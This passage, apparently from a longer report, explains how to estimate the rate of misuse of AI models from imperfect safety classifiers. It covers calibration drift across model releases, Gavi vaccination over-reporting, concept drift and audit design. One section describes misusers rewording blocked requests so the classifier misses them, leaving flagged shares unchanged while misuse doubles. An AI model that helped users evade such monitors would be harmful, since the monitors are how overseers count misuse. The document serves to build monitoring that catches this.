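Wu and Resnick also estimated the weekly share of toxic comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube throughout 2022. They used Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, and calibrated it on about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Five crowdworkers labelled each of these calibration comments, and the majority label was used.

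The choice of assumption affected the results far more than sampling error did. In late 2022, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit if the score distributions were assumed to be fixed, but more toxic if the calibration curve was. Nobody labelled any comments from 2022, so the study cannot establish which ranking was right.

In May 2022, the Perspective API began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick ran the new version on their old labelled sample and got a new calibration curve without collecting more labels. When they assumed fixed score distributions, estimated toxicity still fell sharply as soon as the scores changed. When they assumed a fixed curve, it rose slightly on two platforms and fell slightly on the third. People are unlikely to have suddenly and lastingly changed how they wrote on the same day, so Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to prefer the fixed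 curve.

They recommend the same check in general, which is to apply both assumptions with two independent classifiers and trust the assumption under which the classifiers' estimates agree. This check is biased towards the fixed curve. Two useless classifiers would each give a flat curve, so both would return the original sample's rate every week and agree perfectly. Agreement is better evidence when both classifiers are strong and the estimates have moved noticeably from the starting rate.

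### Reusing one model's calibration for the next

AI companies replace their models often, and a classifier that reads replies as well as requests may make different mistakes with each version. Carrying the old error rates over saves labels, but any mismatch goes straight into the estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the resulting bias for the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the terms of the misuse example, it is:

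bias = [π × (change in s) + (1 − π) × (change in f)] / J

If the new version raises the false positive rate by 0.08 points, dividing by the old calibration's J of 0.795 gives a bias of about 0.10 points, which doubles the apparent misuse rate on the day of the release. In a language where J is 0.3, the same change would add 0.27 points.

Fiedler shows that any method that shares a calibration between models must divide by J. PPI++ avoids this by using labels from each model separately. If it shares labels between models, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

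Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the questions. Two others judged, without seeing the chosen answer, whether the reasoning led to the right one. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table gives estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals.

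| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen 2.5 only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

With the shared calibration, the estimates from both judges put the worse model well ahead, and neither interval came near zero. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, so the uncorrected comparison already favored the worse model. The shared correction divided that gap of −12.7 points by Qwen 2.5's J of 0.38, which gives about −33. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the better model's lead.

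Fiedler recommends checking J for each model and the difference in J between them before sharing a calibration. In biology, both checks would have revealed the problem. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared calibration still gave Gemma 3 a deficit of 8.9 points (3.0 to 15.6) with Mistral Large, although the models' true accuracies were almost equal. With a few hundred labels, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

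For rare misuse, the difference in J is almost useless as a check. A rise in the false positive rate from 0.50% to 0.58% doubles the estimate but lowers J only from 0.795 to 0.794, a change no realistic audit could detect. An analyst should compare the false positive rates directly, and the easiest way is to label flagged conversations from both versions.

### Misusers who adapt

Classifier errors can also change because people respond to enforcement. Someone who loses an account, or whose requests keep getting blocked, has reason to word the next request differently. The classifier's sensitivity then falls among the people the company most wants to count.

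Suppose misuse doubles to 0.2% while sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. The classifier catches half the share of twice as many harmful conversations, so the flagged share stays at 0.58%. Precision also stays at 14%, so an audit of flagged conversations would give the same result as in January. The change would appear only in an audit of unflagged conversations, where auditors should find about six harmful ones in 5,000 instead of one.

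A fall in flags after a crackdown could therefore mean that people stopped, that they learned to avoid detection, or that part of the logging failed. A company can reduce the problem by running a second classifier that counts but never blocks, because users get no feedback from it. But a rewording that gets past the blocking classifier may get past the counting one too, especially if the two were trained on the same examples. The company would also have to leave some conversations it has detected unblocked, which may be indefensible for the most serious harms.

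### Reporters who respond to rewards

People who supply the records can also change them, and vaccination statistics are a well-measured case. From 2000, Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared official reports with household surveys. In 51 countries that received the payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million (5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid $290 million when, by the survey figures, it should have paid about $150 million.

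According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six countries overstated the increase in coverage about fourfold, ten others overstated it more than twofold, and eight understated it. As with EMU, no single correction would have worked for every country.

Gavi responded that no measure is a gold standard, and that surveys may give lower figures because they rely on mothers to remember vaccinations. Poor memory could explain a constant gap, but Lim and colleagues found that the gap widened when payments began, after controlling for differences between countries and years. Poor memory is a less convincing explanation for that. They did not establish how the excess arose, and Lim mentioned both careless recording and pressure on health workers to meet targets.

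FPET's method of taking differences would not have solved this. Worldwide, official coverage rose from 81% in 1999 to 90% in 2006, while survey-based coverage rose from 69% to 74%. Using only the changes in official coverage removes the original 12-point gap, but it counts the 4 points by which the gap widened as real growth.

Despite the over-reporting, vaccination appears to have improved. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* repeated its analysis with DHS data, which had not determined the payments, and found that vaccination with the same vaccine rose by 8 points in eligible countries (95% interval 2 to 14). Gavi discontinued the $20 payments from 2013, according to the Center for Global Development.

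Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, distinguish between governments that mislead donors and governments whose own schools and clinics mislead them. In their example of the latter, several African countries replaced primary school fees with a grant for each pupil, which gave schools a reason to report more pupils. Their summary for the Center for Global Development, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, covers 46 surveys in 21 countries. Official figures exceeded survey figures by 2.4 percentage points before countries abolished fees, and the gap grew by about 10 points afterwards. They also estimate that Gavi's payments led to a 5% overestimate of vaccination coverage across 41 African countries.

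The same thing could happen inside an AI company without anyone lying. If managers judge a safety team by the flagged share, the team has a reason to raise the threshold or to settle doubtful cases in the company's favour. The flagged share would fall, and the old calibration would then produce a lower estimate of misuse. Auditors with a stake in the result could also distort the reference measurement, and no calibration would reveal it. Auditors should therefore work for someone with no stake in the misuse figure.

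### A new definition

A company can also change what it counts as misuse. Wu and Resnick call it concept drift when the correct labels for the same items change between datasets, and they leave it as an open problem.

Suppose a new policy classifies as misuse 500 conversations per million that auditors used to consider harmless, and the classifier flags 100 of them. The misuse rate rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, but the flagged share stays the same because neither the traffic nor the classifier has changed. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, since the classifier now catches 900 of 1,500 harmful conversations. An analyst who keeps using the old error rates will still report 0.10%, the correct rate under the old policy.

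Labellers can cause the same shift without a new policy by becoming stricter or more lenient as staff change. This drift is harder to notice because no document records it.

### Losing the surveys

In the worst case, the reference measurement stops. The US government ended its funding for the DHS in February 2025. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that this terminated a contract worth $236.8 million and halted more than two dozen surveys in progress. Another survey programme, Performance Monitoring for Action, produced yearly family planning figures similar to those from the DHS until its main funding, from the Gates Foundation, ran out in December 2024, according to the Gates Institute's *PMA A Decade of Innovation* (2026).

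Contraceptive use was among the indicators that depended most on the DHS. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, found that the DHS had supplied 70% of the data points since 2015 for the United Nations' contraceptive use indicator.

The DHS survived, however, with $39 million from the Gates Foundation and $4 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). As of about May 2026, the programme had released data from six surveys in six months and had 15 more underway, according to Short Fabic's *The Current Status of The Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). The programme is narrower than it was, some countries are still looking for money, and the Gates grant ends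 in mid-2028. A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

When a survey is delayed, FPET lacks a new data point, and nobody can check whether the clinic records are still as reliable as they were. In the earlier example with typical client records, the 95% interval was 10.5 points wide four years after a survey. It would widen to only 12.6 points after eight years, but that figure assumes the records' reliability hasn't changed.

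An AI company's audits are similarly vulnerable, since they usually depend on one budget and one set of rules about who may read users' conversations.

### Overlaps and fixed test sets

When a company replaces its classifier, it should run the old and new ones on the same conversations for a few weeks. Any difference in the flagged share must then come from the classifiers. Running both roughly doubles the computing needed. The company can also run the new classifier on conversations that auditors have already labelled, as Wu and Resnick did. The old audit will contain few of the conversations that only the new classifier flags, so auditors should label a few hundred of those as well.

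A new model version requires a different kind of overlap, in which the company assigns users to the old and new versions at random. Both groups should then contain the same share of misusers at first. With a million conversations in each group, the difference in flagged share has a standard error of about 0.011 percentage points, so a rise of 0.08 points in the false positive rate would be easy to detect. This works only if misuse is defined by what users ask for. If only harmful replies count, the new version may have changed the misuse rate itself. Random assignment also delays the full release, and the comparison becomes less reliable as users learn how the new version behaves.

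A fixed set of labelled conversations can reveal other changes. The company can run the classifier on the set every month to detect any change in the classifier, provided nobody has trained it on those conversations. It can also mix conversations from the set into the auditors' queue, without telling them which ones, to check whether they have become stricter. Five hundred repeats would use about a tenth of the labels in an audit of 5,500. But a fixed set contains only old conversations, so it cannot reveal evasion or a new kind of harmless use. Privacy rules may also limit how long the company can keep it.

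### Letting the error rates drift

The joint model can let the false positive rate take a random step each month instead of holding it constant. If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, the rate is uncertain by about 0.05 points after six months. Dividing by J gives an uncertainty of 0.06 points in the misuse rate, so the 95% interval extends about 0.12 points either way from this source alone. That is discouraging for a misuse rate of 0.1%, but a narrower interval would assume that the false positive rate was stable, which nobody had checked.

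Drift in the false positive rate also changes the estimate itself, because the model now attributes an unexpected rise in flags partly to misuse and partly to false positives. Suppose traffic is heavy enough that chance hardly affects the flagged share, and the misuse rate typically moves by 0.02 percentage points a month. If the false positive rate typically moves by the same amount, the rise in the flagged share from 0.58% to 0.66% moves the estimated misuse rate from 0.10% to about 0.14%. The new estimate would be about 0.19% if the false positive rate typically moved by 0.005 points a month, and about 0.11% if it moved by 0.04 points.

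Identifying the misuse rate therefore now depends on the assumed drift, and past audits are the only direct evidence about that drift. Five audits provide four changes, and a standard deviation estimated from four changes is commonly wrong by a third or more. A random step centred on zero describes gradual change better than the sudden jump a release can cause, so the model should allow larger steps in release months.

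### Auditing after a release

Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from the newer data and checking which properties stayed the same. A company could do this whenever it releases a model or changes a classifier. At ten releases a year, labelling 200 flagged conversations each time would take 2,000 labels, and the company could usually tell a doubling of misuse from a burst of false positives.

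The company cannot detect a fall in sensitivity from those labels, because that requires labeling thousands of unflagged conversations. Repeating the full audit of 5,500 conversations after each of the year's ten releases would take 55,000 labels, so most companies would have to save it for the largest changes. Fiedler notes a similar limit on how many labels a shared calibration can save, since checking whether two models can share one requires labels from both. If the measured error rates stay the same across several releases, the company has some reason to check less often.

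Some audits have to happen on a schedule, not only after a release or a jump in the flagged share. In the evasion example, misuse doubled with no release and no change in the flagged share.
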